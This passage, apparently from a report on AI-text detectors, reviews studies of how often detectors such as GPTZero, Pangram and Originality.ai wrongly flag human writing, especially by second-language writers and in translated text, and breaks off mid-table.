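Jabarian and Imas also report rates for each genre. For these they gave every detector its own threshold in each genre, the one with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate on the same texts:

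| Genre | Average words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram | OpenAI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 52% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| News | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 78% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 53% |

The commercial detectors did worst on the two kinds of review, which are the shortest texts. Pangram's false-positive rate rose on reviews because its thresholds were fitted to catch nearly every AI-written one. The thresholds were 0.008 for Amazon reviews and 0.002 for restaurant reviews, so it flagged nearly anything with a score above zero. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it flagged no human passage of any length.

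GPTZero's errors on short texts do not depend on the threshold in this way. Of its roughly 14 false positives, about five were among the 200 Amazon reviews. In a separate analysis of about 160 passages under 50 words, it flagged 3.0% of the Amazon reviews, 1.7% of the blog posts and 3.3% of the restaurant reviews. These percentages come from very few texts. The last is probably one review out of 30, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 17%. Originality.ai refused to score some passages because they were too short, which is arguably the better response.

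Pangram's highest self-reported false-positive rate is 0.23%, for recipes, which is more than 50 times its rate for academic essays. The rate is 0.07% for how-to articles and 0.05% for poems. Emi attributes the high rates for recipes and poems to their short length, lack of complete sentences and rarity online, and advises against scanning mathematics, instruction manuals and anything written from a template. News and scientific papers are also formulaic, but Pangram's training data includes a great deal of both.

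The ranking of categories differs for other makers' detectors. Winston AI's Luka flagged 1.95% of Stack Overflow posts (answers to programming questions), 1.15% of poems, 0.85% of Reddit posts and no recipes. The 5,000 texts covered 11 categories, an average of about 450 each, so the true rate in a category with no flags could still be as high as about 0.8%. A university or publisher cannot assume that a kind of writing is safe from false flags just because one detector rarely flagged it.

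Tests of the same detector disagree most clearly on fiction. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.7% of the fiction in Epoch AI's test, 0.4% of the creative writing in GPTZero's and 0.3% of the novels in Jabarian and Imas's. The three tests used different versions of the detector. Jabarian and Imas also used novels from before 2000, while Epoch AI used short fiction available online. A few authors with unusual styles could also explain much of the gap. An editor who relied on the result for novels would badly underestimate the risk to the short-story writers in Epoch AI's sample. Pangram and GPTZero had no false positives on either Epoch AI's fiction or GPTZero's creative writing.

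### The 2019 open detector

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether detectors wrongly flag autistic writers more often. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, one per author, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut the posts to exactly 300 words to remove the effect of length, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but it shows bias only in a detector built to recognise GPT-2. The posts also run up to 2024, so some may be AI-written, and forum membership is a rough guide to who is autistic. Another free detector gave exactly the same scores, so some websites may be running the 2019 model under another name. The researchers did not test any current commercial products, so whether Pangram or GPTZero treats autistic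 writers differently remains unknown. Testing that would require texts of known date by people known to be autistic.

These low rates are hard to reconcile with the 95% that Jabarian and Imas found for the same family of detector. Li and Wan's figures for a larger version also give a low rate, 2.9% of *RAID*'s human texts at the same threshold. But Park and colleagues found that the 2019 detector flagged 93.1% of their manuscripts. Differences in the texts could explain some of this gap, but probably not a jump from 2% to 95%.

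A mix-up of labels would explain the 95% false-positive rate. The detector gives each text two probabilities, one for "real" and one for "fake", which add up to one. A program that reads the wrong one turns a false-positive rate of 5% into 95%. The same error would make the detector appear to catch almost all text from current chatbots, because a model trained only on GPT-2's output should miss most of it. Jabarian and Imas do report that it flagged at least 98% of such passages, which is implausible for a model with that training. Checking their published logs would settle whether the labels were swapped. Until someone does, the 95% is weak evidence about the detector itself, though anyone who downloads it without testing it on known human text could make the same mistake.

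### The figures from 2023

The most widely quoted false-positive rate, 61.3%, is much higher than any of the commercial ones above. It is the average for seven detectors tested in 2023 on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, so it does not estimate the rate for English prose in general. Schnell, who describes the test, cautions that the result does not necessarily apply to current systems.

Some commercial detectors already had fairly low false-positive rates on ordinary academic prose in 2023. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found that GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.9% of human-written abstracts. But GPTZero detected only 24.3% of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written, so its false-positive rate was low partly because it classified almost everything as human. In GPTZero's own test that November, both it and Turnitin had a false-positive rate of 2%, about twice the limit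 Turnitin claimed for its detector.

In 2024, the *RAID* benchmark found that many detectors still flagged human writing and that those with low false-positive rates tended to miss more AI text, according to Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024). Chris Callison-Burch, who worked on the benchmark, called many of the detector makers' claims "too good to be true".

Since then both kinds of error have fallen in the leading products. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 3% of AI-written passages, depending on the chatbot. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that chatbots had written from a basic prompt, and GPTZero missed two. So the makers did not lower their false-positive rates simply by raising the threshold. But both detectors missed about a tenth of the passages in which a chatbot imitated a particular author, so the trade-off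 remains.

Better results on public archives could partly reflect detectors' training on them, but results on private essays also seem better. GPTZero 3.9's false-positive rate on the essays for the master's program was well below the 1% to 2% that Businessweek measured in 2024. The comparison is rough because the applicants and the labels differed.

Some publicly available detectors have not improved in this way. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five tools on ten of the organisation's own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Pangram gave every article a score of 0%, and Originality.ai and Grammarly stayed below 10%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, with four above 50%, including an obituary of Joan Didion at 66%. Sidekicker.ai rated all ten between 71% and 100% AI-written. Ten articles are far too few to show that a detector is safe, since a tool that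 flagged none of them could still wrongly flag 25% of similar articles. But Sidekicker.ai almost certainly flags more than two thirds of articles like these.

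## False-positive rates for people writing in a second language

The belief that detectors are biased against second-language writers comes mostly from a small test in March 2023. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so no chatbot wrote them. The average false-positive rate was about 61% on the TOEFL essays and 5% on the American ones.

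The often-quoted false-positive rate of 61.3% comes from the journal version, which Times Higher Education covered in *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’*. The preprint gives 61.22%, or 390 false positives in 637 verdicts, from seven detectors on 91 essays. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, and at least one flagged 89 (97.8%). *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) misreports this last result, stating that a single detector flagged nearly 98%. The 97.8% is the risk to a student whose teacher runs the essay through all seven detectors and believes any that flags it.

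### Vocabulary and predictability

Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors were reacting to limited vocabulary. Learners who know fewer words use the common ones more often, and language models assign common words high probabilities, so the text has low perplexity. Most of the seven detectors used GPT-2 as their underlying model. The 18 essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

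To test the idea, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. They then asked ChatGPT to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. Perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The result for the American essays is hard to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten them, so a flag was no longer clearly a mistake. The result for the TOEFL essays is more convincing. They also contained ChatGPT's wording, which should have led to more flags if the detectors were good at recognising AI, but flags fell by four fifths.

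Liang and colleagues also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted for ICLR 2023, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, with a p-value of 0.035 on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07. With so many papers, a large difference would normally give a much smaller p-value, so the gap in published abstracts is probably modest.

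Mistakes have the opposite effect to a small vocabulary, because a language model does not expect them. Here are three invented versions of one sentence:

> Smoking gives harm for people health, so restaurants must to ban it.

> Smoking is bad for people's health, so restaurants should ban it.

> Smoking ruins a good dinner and two good lungs, so restaurants should show it the door.

Correct, plain wording is probably the most predictable to a language model. Fixing the grammar in a learner's text can therefore lower its perplexity, while replacing simple words with livelier ones raises it. If so, the writers most at risk of being wrongly flagged are careful learners who make few mistakes and use simple words.

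Replacing a perplexity-based detector with a trained classifier may not solve the problem of false positives on second-language writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that classifiers, too, respond largely to how typical a text is, and that training cannot simply remove the bias because the detector uses typicality to recognise AI text. How much this matters in practice depends on how far a given detector's threshold is from ordinary second-language prose, which can only be determined by testing the detector on such prose.

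### Objections to the TOEFL test

The sample is small, but chance cannot explain the result. If a single detector flags 61% of 91 essays, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 71%, far above the 5% for the American essays. A bigger problem is that all 91 essays came from one website and one exam, so they are weak evidence of how often detectors wrongly flag a Spanish engineer's report or a Nigerian student's dissertation. Liang and colleagues called their work a pilot study and asked for larger and more varied samples.

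The two groups also differed in more than their first language. The TOEFL writers were taking an exam that many candidates prepare for by memorising stock openings and linking phrases, and essays posted on a forum may be model answers. The American writers were young teenagers, and a language model would often assign low probability to their spelling and grammar. The public version of their essays also replaces names with tags such as "@PERSON1", which could have made the essays look more human to a detector unless the researchers removed the tags. A fairer comparison would have used essays on the same TOEFL questions by native speakers of similar age to the TOEFL writers.

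Both sets of essays were also fairly short, and most detector makers recommend a minimum length because short texts give unreliable scores.

Finally, the detectors are out of date. One of the seven was OpenAI's 2019 model for recognising GPT-2, and another was the March 2023 version of GPTZero, which its maker has since replaced many times. The 61.3% figure is good evidence that several tools in use at the time wrongly flagged many of these TOEFL essays, but it is not an estimate of any current product's false-positive rate.

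### Manuscripts before and after editing

A much larger study compares two versions of the same document instead of documents by different people. Park and colleagues obtained 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025, each with the version that a native-speaking editor returned. Just over half came through academic editing and more than a third through admissions editing. The researchers treat the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 as predating ChatGPT. December 2022 falls after its release, but one month out of 60 can hardly affect the results.

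The company's rules allowed editors to use AI-based grammar checkers to fix mechanical errors but not to rewrite text. Editors typically made substantial changes to the wording but kept the content the same. In the median document, the added and deleted text together came to 17.5% of the original length, while the word count barely changed.

The researchers ran 13 open detectors on both versions. The table shows the share of the 2018–2022 documents that each detector flagged. The last column gives each detector's false-positive rate on *RAID*'s human texts at a threshold of 0.5, if Li and Wan report it.

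| Detector | As written | After editing | *RAID* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% | |
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% | |
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% | |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, 2019) | 93.1% | 93.9% | 6.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% | 3.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% | |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% | |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% | |
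| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% | |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% | |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The study has no native-speaker comparison group, so a high rate may only mean that the detector flags nearly all human writing. GLTR clearly does, since it flagged *RAID*'s general human texts at nearly as high a rate. Fast-DetectGPT's rates on the two collections are also close.

### Why editing had opposite effects

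Editing raised the false-positive rate for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ by six or seven percentage points and lowered it for MAGE by nine. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ use the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words in a text. Replacing an odd phrase with the usual one makes the text more predictable, which these detectors treat as a sign of machine writing. Scores also rose for the four simplest statistical detectors, at the top of the table, but they already flagged almost everything, so their false-positive rates could hardly rise.

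MAGE was trained on labelled human and AI texts, and Park and colleagues suggest that such detectors rely on higher-level patterns. Its human examples may have been mostly fluent, so awkward English looked unlike them until an editor fixed it. RADAR, another trained classifier, shifted slightly in the same direction, but RoBERTa shifted slightly the other way, so the type of detector does not reliably predict the effect of editing.

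The effect grew with the amount of editing. When the researchers divided the documents into fifths by how much the editors had changed, MAGE's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell by 0.03 in the least edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most edited. Still, the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in how any detector's score changed, so an author could not use it to predict how a particular paper's score would change.

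These results seem to contradict the TOEFL experiment, in which more native-sounding words led to fewer flags, but the interventions were different. ChatGPT had instructions to improve the vocabulary, which made the essays less predictable, while the Wordvice editors mainly corrected and smoothed the prose.

The study also offers an indirect test for a language gap, because documents that needed heavy editing were probably, on average, written by people with weaker English. MAGE flagged 25.3% of the documents in which the changes exceeded a fifth of the original length, compared with about 20% of all documents. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 25% of both groups, and RADAR flagged a slightly smaller share of the heavily edited documents. Weaker English therefore seems to have raised the risk of a false flag with MAGE but not with the other two detectors. This evidence is rough, because the amount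 of editing also depends on the type of document and on what the client paid for.

### How far to trust the manuscript rates

Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. They warn that the absolute rates depend on this choice. For the log-likelihood detector, the conversion flags any text whose log-perplexity is below 5. In the Binoculars test, the unreleased Bob Dylan song had a log-perplexity of 3.3 and *A Tale of Two Cities* had 2.7, although a different language model produced those figures. Nearly all fluent prose would fall below 5, so the 99.8% rate reflects a badly placed threshold and doesn't show a particular bias against second-language writers.

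The 0.0% for Binoculars is also doubtful. In Binoculars, a low ratio indicates machine text, but the published conversion gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers inverted the ratio before converting it. If they did, the average score of 0.384 corresponds to an original ratio of about 1.10, which is safely human, and the 0.0% is a strong result. If they didn't, the average ratio is about 0.91, barely above Binoculars' threshold of 0.901. Many of the manuscripts could then have fallen below the threshold, which would make the true false-positive rate high.

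Swapped labels may explain Jabarian and Imas's 95% for OpenAI's 2019 detector, and they could also explain RoBERTa's 93.1%. If so, RoBERTa's true rate would be 6.9%, close to its 6.6% on *RAID*. Correcting the labels would also reverse the apparent effect of editing on this detector. RADAR's figure could have the same cause, or RADAR could really be bad at judging academic prose by second-language writers.

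Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. In its main list of rates, MAGE's rate falls from 16.7% to 7.6% after editing, but in another table for the same period it falls from 21.9% to 8.9%. RADAR's rate on the unedited documents is 88.3% in one place and 75.8% in another. DiVeye's rate rises slightly after editing in one place and falls slightly in another. The differences are too large to be rounding errors, and the paper doesn't explain them.

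One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which supplied the documents. The company might benefit if people trusted detectors less, but the finding that professional editing can make a flag more likely does little to help it sell editing. A more important limitation is that the researchers tested no commercial detectors, so their results don't directly measure how Turnitin, GPTZero or Pangram perform.

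### Tests that find little or no gap

The most relevant evidence on a current commercial detector is in a footnote to the admissions study, where Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for applicants who submitted scores from the TOEFL or IELTS, a similar exam. All the applicants answered the same questions at similar length for the same purpose, so this comparison avoids most of the problems of the TOEFL test.

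The footnote does not give counts for each group, but a rough calculation shows how large a gap the study could have missed. Across all six years, 1,580 applicants reported language scores. If they were spread evenly over the years, about 830 of them applied in the control years. GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants. If that rate were the same for both groups, it would have flagged about 7 of these 830 and 25 of the remaining 3,100 or so. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would then run from about 0.5 to 2.4. The study therefore can't rule out that applicants with language scores were flagged twice as often as the others, but even then their rate would be about 2%, far below 61%.

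In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. Most of this difference probably comes from international applicants using AI more, because there was no sign of a gap before ChatGPT. Without the older essays, the difference could be mistaken for detector bias. People who apply to a selective American master's program usually write better English than the average learner, so the result may not hold for beginners.

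Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) also found no sign of bias against non-native speakers in detectors they trained on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate schools. The detectors were close to 100% accurate. The researchers work at ETS, which runs both the GRE and the TOEFL and has an interest in showing that it can police its exams fairly. But ETS also has a huge supply of genuine essays by native and non-native speakers on the same questions, which few other testers have.

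Hao (2026), also from ETS, explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that this setting is easier because the questions, time limit and answer format are fixed and many genuine human answers are available. He trained detectors on GPT-2 perplexity scores for human and AI-written answers to two GRE questions. The best detectors separated human from AI essays very well when the test essays came from the same AI model as the training essays.

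Liang and colleagues blamed the bias they found in 2023 on the same signal, GPT-2's perplexity scores. Perplexity may therefore be less harmful when a detector has been trained on second-language candidates' answers to the same question, because it can learn that their plain wording is normal. A general-purpose detector has not been trained on the essays of a particular class. The GRE result shows that a fair detector is possible, but it is weak evidence that any product a university can buy is fair.

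Turnitin tested its own detector after the 2023 findings and, according to Chambers and Kelley, reported a statistically significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. This result comes from the detector's maker, and a difference that is not statistically significant can still exist. But there is good reason to expect the gap to shrink as texts get longer.

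A perplexity score is an average over many words, so chance affects it less in a longer text. As an invented example, suppose that at 150 words the scores of human essays vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, and that the average native essay is three points on the safe side of the threshold and the average second-language essay two points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the detector will wrongly flag about 0.1% of native essays and 2.3% of second-language essays. At 600 words the standard deviation halves, and the rates fall to almost zero and 0.003%. The calculation exaggerates the benefit of length because some people write predictably however long the essay is, but it shows how a detector could be unfair in a short exam answer and nearly fair in a term paper.

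A study of letters to a dermatology journal, which compared letters from 2020 and 2024 by authors in three Asian countries with letters by American authors, supports the same conclusion. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, a comment on the study, note that the detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, explain that after ChatGPT had polished the letters for readability, the detectors marked 75% to 85% as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background. In this study, using ChatGPT affected the detectors' results far more than the writer's first language did.

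### Newer tests that still find a gap

In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on 72 journal abstracts published in or before 2021. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half were by authors in countries where English is neither an official language nor widely spoken. Pratama concluded that the tools disproportionately disadvantaged non-native authors.

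Both groups' abstracts come from the same nine journals, which is a better comparison than exam candidates with schoolchildren. But with 36 abstracts in each group, only a large gap can be distinguished from chance. If a tool flagged none of the native speakers' abstracts, it would have to flag at least six of the others (17%) for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pratama also counted any verdict other than "human" as an error, including "mixed" and "uncertain", which gives higher rates than the strict labels that Isley and colleagues used. This difference in counting, the different versions of GPTZero, and the shortness of abstracts may explain why the two studies reach different conclusions about the tool.

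Du and Koga object to using an author's country as a stand-in for native language, because many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language. Their point about the dermatology letters applies equally to Pratama's abstracts and to the ICLR papers. Misclassifying writers this way usually makes the measured gap between native and second-language writers smaller than the real one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of native writers and 10% of second-language writers, and a third of the supposedly native group are really second-language writers. The measured rate for that group would be 4.7%, and a fivefold difference in risk would look like a twofold one.

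*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which essays by learners of English were labeled machine-written more often across sixteen systems, so one faulty detector can't explain the result. However, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* argues that researchers tend to look for the cause in the writer and overlook the writing conditions. For example, learners' essays are often timed answers to set questions, and native speakers might also write predictably under those conditions.

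Li and Wan tested detectors on essays by 2,569 university students from the ICNALE collection, which covers learners across Asia and some native speakers. Every student wrote on the same two topics, a ban on smoking in restaurants and the importance of part-time jobs, which made the essays more comparable. They found that proficiency and language environment affected the accuracy of nearly every open detector they tried.

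Li and Wan's accuracy figures combine human and AI-written essays, with twelve AI-written essays for each human one. If a detector wrongly flagged 13 percentage points more of one group's human essays, its accuracy for that group would fall by only one point. Most of the differences they found could therefore come from the AI essays, which the models wrote while imitating students of different levels. Calculating the false-positive rate on the human essays alone would fix this, but there were only 73 native speakers, so even if none of their essays were flagged, the result would be compatible with a true rate of 4%.

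*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* by Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026) is weaker evidence. They looked for features such as formulaic language and low lexical diversity in manuscripts by one second-language author, whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. Their simulated detector flagged 62% of the sample under one rule and 38% under another. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate for second-language writers, because they didn't run a real detector for these figures and they chose the author because of earlier flags.

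### Which detectors to worry about, and a test that would settle it

The studies suggest that some detectors wrongly flag second-language writers more often than native speakers, while others show little or no gap. The risk is greatest with tools that compare a text's predictability with a general threshold, especially on texts under about 300 words. It seems to be small for GPTZero's strictest label on essays of 250 to 500 words by fairly advanced writers. None of the studies compares the two groups using Pangram, whose low overall false-positive rate could hide a higher rate for learners. The evidence on current commercial detectors is weakest for beginners, although they are the most likely to have a limited vocabulary.

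A university could settle the question for its own detector as follows:

1. Collect essays from before the cut-off by both groups, written for the same courses, in answer to the same questions and under the same time limit. Exam scripts are ideal. Use the students' recorded first language, not their nationality.
2. Take one essay per student, so that no student's habits count twice. Record the second-language students' English test scores, so that beginners and advanced writers can be compared separately.
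3. Run the current version of the detector on the full essays, using the label that would lead to an accusation.
4. Cut every essay to its first 300 words and run the detector again. If a gap appears only in the shortened essays, a minimum length may be enough to protect students.

The number of essays a university needs depends on how small a difference in false-positive rates it wants to detect. If the rate is 1% for native speakers and 2% for second-language writers, it would need about 2,300 essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few departments have that many, so several universities would probably have to pool their archives.

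Public collections can provide a quick first check. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, uses American school essays labelled by whether the writer is an English learner. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) used another collection of over 25,000 essays on 15 topics, which records each student's first-language background. Detector makers may have trained on either collection, so finding no gap in false-positive rates between the groups would be only mildly reassuring. If a gap appears even on essays the detector may have seen, that would be a bad sign for how it treats new ones.

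Chatbots need the same test before anyone uses them as detectors. The study of the 25,000 essays found that when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave a definite answer about a student's first-language background, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers increased when it had correctly identified their background. The matched essays could be used to test separately whether recognising a second-language writer also changes a chatbot's judgement of whether a person or an AI wrote the essay.

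## False-positive rates for translated writing

Translation-assisted writing is text that a person composes in one language and software translates into another. For example, a student with limited English might write an essay in Spanish, translate it with a program such as DeepL and hand in the English version. The argument and examples are the student's, but the software chose nearly all the English words, and detectors analyze only the words. Whether a flag on such an essay is a false positive depends on what the institution allows.

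### When a flag on a translation is an error

Translation programs are closely related to chatbots. Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016, and DeepL has used them since its launch in 2017. Such a program builds a translation piece by piece, choosing words that are probable given the original and the translation so far. Unlike a chatbot, it can't answer an essay question. A chatbot asked to translate a student's essay and improve the style may add points that the student never made. Some people also translate text there and back, for instance from English into Spanish and into English again, to smooth their own prose or to disguise text that they copied or generated.

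Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, describe two common rules for people who review scientific papers. One bans all use of language models. The other allows them for paraphrasing and correcting grammar, as long as a person supplies the content, and the researchers treat translation as a form of this polishing. If a person wrote the original, the two rules judge a flag on the translation as follows:

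| Who or what translated the text | Rule that allows language help | Rule that bans language models |
|---|---|---|
| A human translator | Error | Error |
| Google Translate or DeepL | Error | Open to dispute, unless the rule mentions translation programs |
| A chatbot, asked only to translate | Error | Correct about the use of AI, wrong if it means that AI composed the text |
| A chatbot, asked to translate and improve | Error, unless the chatbot added content | Correct about the use of AI |
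| Software, there and back | Error if the rule allows paraphrasing | Depends on the software, as above |

The fourth row is the hardest to apply. Saha and colleagues found that language models sometimes added new content to a review when the reviewer also uploaded the paper or did not tell the model to preserve the content. Detectors classed the resulting reviews as "AI" significantly more often. A careless translation request could well have the same effect.

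Language courses need a different rule when an essay is supposed to show how well a student writes English. The teacher then wants to know if the wording came from DeepL, so a flag is useful even though "AI-written" is the wrong label. The rates below count every flag on a person's own text as an error, which fits institutions that allow language help.

### Why software translation can trigger a flag

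A German writer might complain that an application "liegt seit Wochen auf Eis" (literally, "has been lying on ice for weeks"). A translation program will probably write "has been on hold for weeks", while a human translator might keep the image and write "has been in the freezer for weeks". The program's version is easier to predict, so its perplexity is lower.

García-Romero, Esplà-Gomis and Sánchez-Martínez (2025), in *Automatic Machine Translation Detection Using a Surrogate Multilingual Translation Model*, compared human and machine translations of the same news sentences. The machine translations had consistently lower perplexity per word, whichever program produced them, but the difference is hard to use on a single sentence. The researchers trained LLMixtic, which had come first among 125 entries in a competition to detect machine-generated text, to tell the two kinds of translation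 apart. It was right 49% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method, which also uses the original sentence, was right 60% to 80% of the time. Over a whole essay, though, translation might push a detector's score past its threshold even if no single sentence looks suspicious.

### Why an archive of old text is not enough

Text from before ChatGPT can contain machine translation. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 Kazakh passages that were online before ChatGPT's release. Ozaman, a native speaker, read a random sample of 52 and judged that five read like machine translation. This is one reader's impression, but it suggests that a noticeable share of the archive may be machine-translated. The problem is probably greatest in languages with little original writing online. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) notes that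 the Cebuano and Swedish Wikipedias contain millions of automatically created pages.

If a detector flags a machine-translated passage in the archive, the tester will count a false positive on human writing, although a person may not have chosen the words. The archive also can't show how often detectors flag translation-assisted writing today, because writers now use newer software. Results for a student's essay that went through Google Translate in 2015 don't reliably predict results for one that goes through a chatbot in 2026.

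The solution is to take dated texts that people wrote in another language before the cut-off and translate them with current software. The date shows that no chatbot composed the original, and the translation is the kind that writers now submit. Testers also need to check that the originals aren't translations, since an old Kazakh page may have been translated from Russian.

### Translation into English in 2023

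For *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023), nine researchers each wrote one text in English and another in Bosnian, Czech, German, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish or Swedish. Each text was about 10,000 characters long and had never been online. They translated the non-English texts into English, three with DeepL and six with Google Translate, and ran both sets through 14 detectors. They knew who had written each text, so they did not need originals dated before chatbots.

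A verdict counted as a false accusation if the detector rated the text as AI-written or probably AI-written. There were 3 false accusations in 126 verdicts on the English texts (2.4%) and 14 in 126 on the translations (11.1%). GPTZero produced all three on the English texts and six on the translations. Five other tools produced the remaining eight.

Translation changed the scores more than the number of false accusations shows. The detector Check For AI rated all nine English texts as human with high confidence, but none of the translations. Only one translation scored high enough to count as a false accusation, so a lower threshold would have produced more.

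Turnitin made no errors on the translations, but with nine texts its true false-positive rate could still have been as high as 28%. Content at Scale also made none, but it classified all 36 AI-written texts as human too. Because all fourteen detectors judged the same nine translations, the results are weak evidence about translated writing in general, and the products have changed since 2023. The test is still good evidence that translation raised the risk of false positives with some of the tools teachers used then.

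### There and back with Google Translate

The highest recent rate comes from a detector maker's test of its own product. In *Does AI Translation Impact AI Detection?*, Originality.ai took 498 human-written English samples, translated them into Spanish and Portuguese with Google Translate, and then translated the results back into English. It scanned every version:

| Version of the human text | Detector model | Flagged |
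|---|---|---|
| Original English | Lite 1.0.2 | 0.40% |
| Spanish | Multi-language | 2.21% |
| Portuguese | Multi-language | 0.40% |
| English, by way of Spanish | Lite 1.0.2 | 28.02% |
| English, by way of Portuguese | Lite 1.0.2 | 27.84% |

The first and last two rows are comparable because the same model scored them, and the jump from 0.4% to 28% is far too large to be chance. (Neither of the last two rates matches a whole number of texts out of 498, so a few samples seem to have dropped out.) The detector flagged all 498 samples written by GPT-4o in every version, so it could still recognise AI text, but it now mistook more than a quarter of the human samples for it.

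Originality.ai concludes that direct translation carries little risk. That is reasonable for a company that translates its English website into Spanish, but the test did not cover a student who writes in Spanish and submits in English. The closest test is the second half of the round trip, where Google Translate turned Spanish into English and the English model scored it. But that Spanish was already machine-translated and had probably lost some of its unusual phrasing, so 28% may be too high for the student. The 2.21% is no better as an estimate, because it comes from a different model scoring text in a different language.

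Saha and colleagues ran a similar test, using a language model instead of Google Translate to translate peer reviews from 2017 or earlier into German, Chinese or Japanese and back. On the untouched reviews, Pangram made no errors and GPTZero labelled 1% "AI". After a language model had polished the reviews for grammar and clarity, Pangram labelled 3.1% "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. Translation raised the rates similarly, but light Grammarly-style corrections did not. The reviews are public and the detectors may have been trained on them, so Saha and colleagues warn that their results for untouched text may be too favourable.

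### Books that chatbots translated

The most favourable result comes from Translate Book, a company that sells AI translation. Its *Translating With AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors* (2026) tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 500 passages from 100 books, translated mostly by versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Pangram labelled 495 passages "Human written", three as some degree of AI-assisted and two "AI detected". The false-positive rate is 0.4% (95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%) if only the "AI detected" passages count, and 1% if the AI-assisted ones count too.

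The seller has an interest in reporting a low false-positive rate, but some of the test's weaknesses would raise the measured rate. The post gives no dates for the books, so a few authors may have used AI, which could only have added flags. A bigger limitation is that only 76 of the passages were in English. None received the "AI detected" label, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%, or more if several passages came from the same book.

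The 66 passages in American English averaged an AI score of 10.3%, against 0.8% for German and 1.4% for Dutch. Passages scoring below about 20% generally counted as human, so the English ones were on average closer to the boundary. Language and genre overlap in this sample, and the seller warns against reading much into either. The higher English scores are still a reason not to assume that the overall rate of 0.4% applies to a student's English essay.

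Pangram's training may help explain the low rate. Emi and colleagues list translation among the changes the company made to texts before training version 3.1. If translated human texts kept their "human" label, the detector would have learned not to treat translation as a sign of AI writing. Later versions may not do the same. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, the documentation for Pangram 4.1, dated 19 October 2026, lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. Universities that run 4.1 on translated essays therefore can't rely on the company's published error rates.

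### Dated originals in Russian

Ozaman came closest to the design that starts from dated originals, taking Russian web text from before 2022 and translating it into Kazakh. Two chatbot models translated 144 passages and NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, did 198. Ozaman set each detector's threshold so that it would flag 1% of a separate set of human Kazakh passages, then ran it on the translations:

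| Detector | Translations flagged, of 342 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, with a Kazakh model | 1 | 0.3% |
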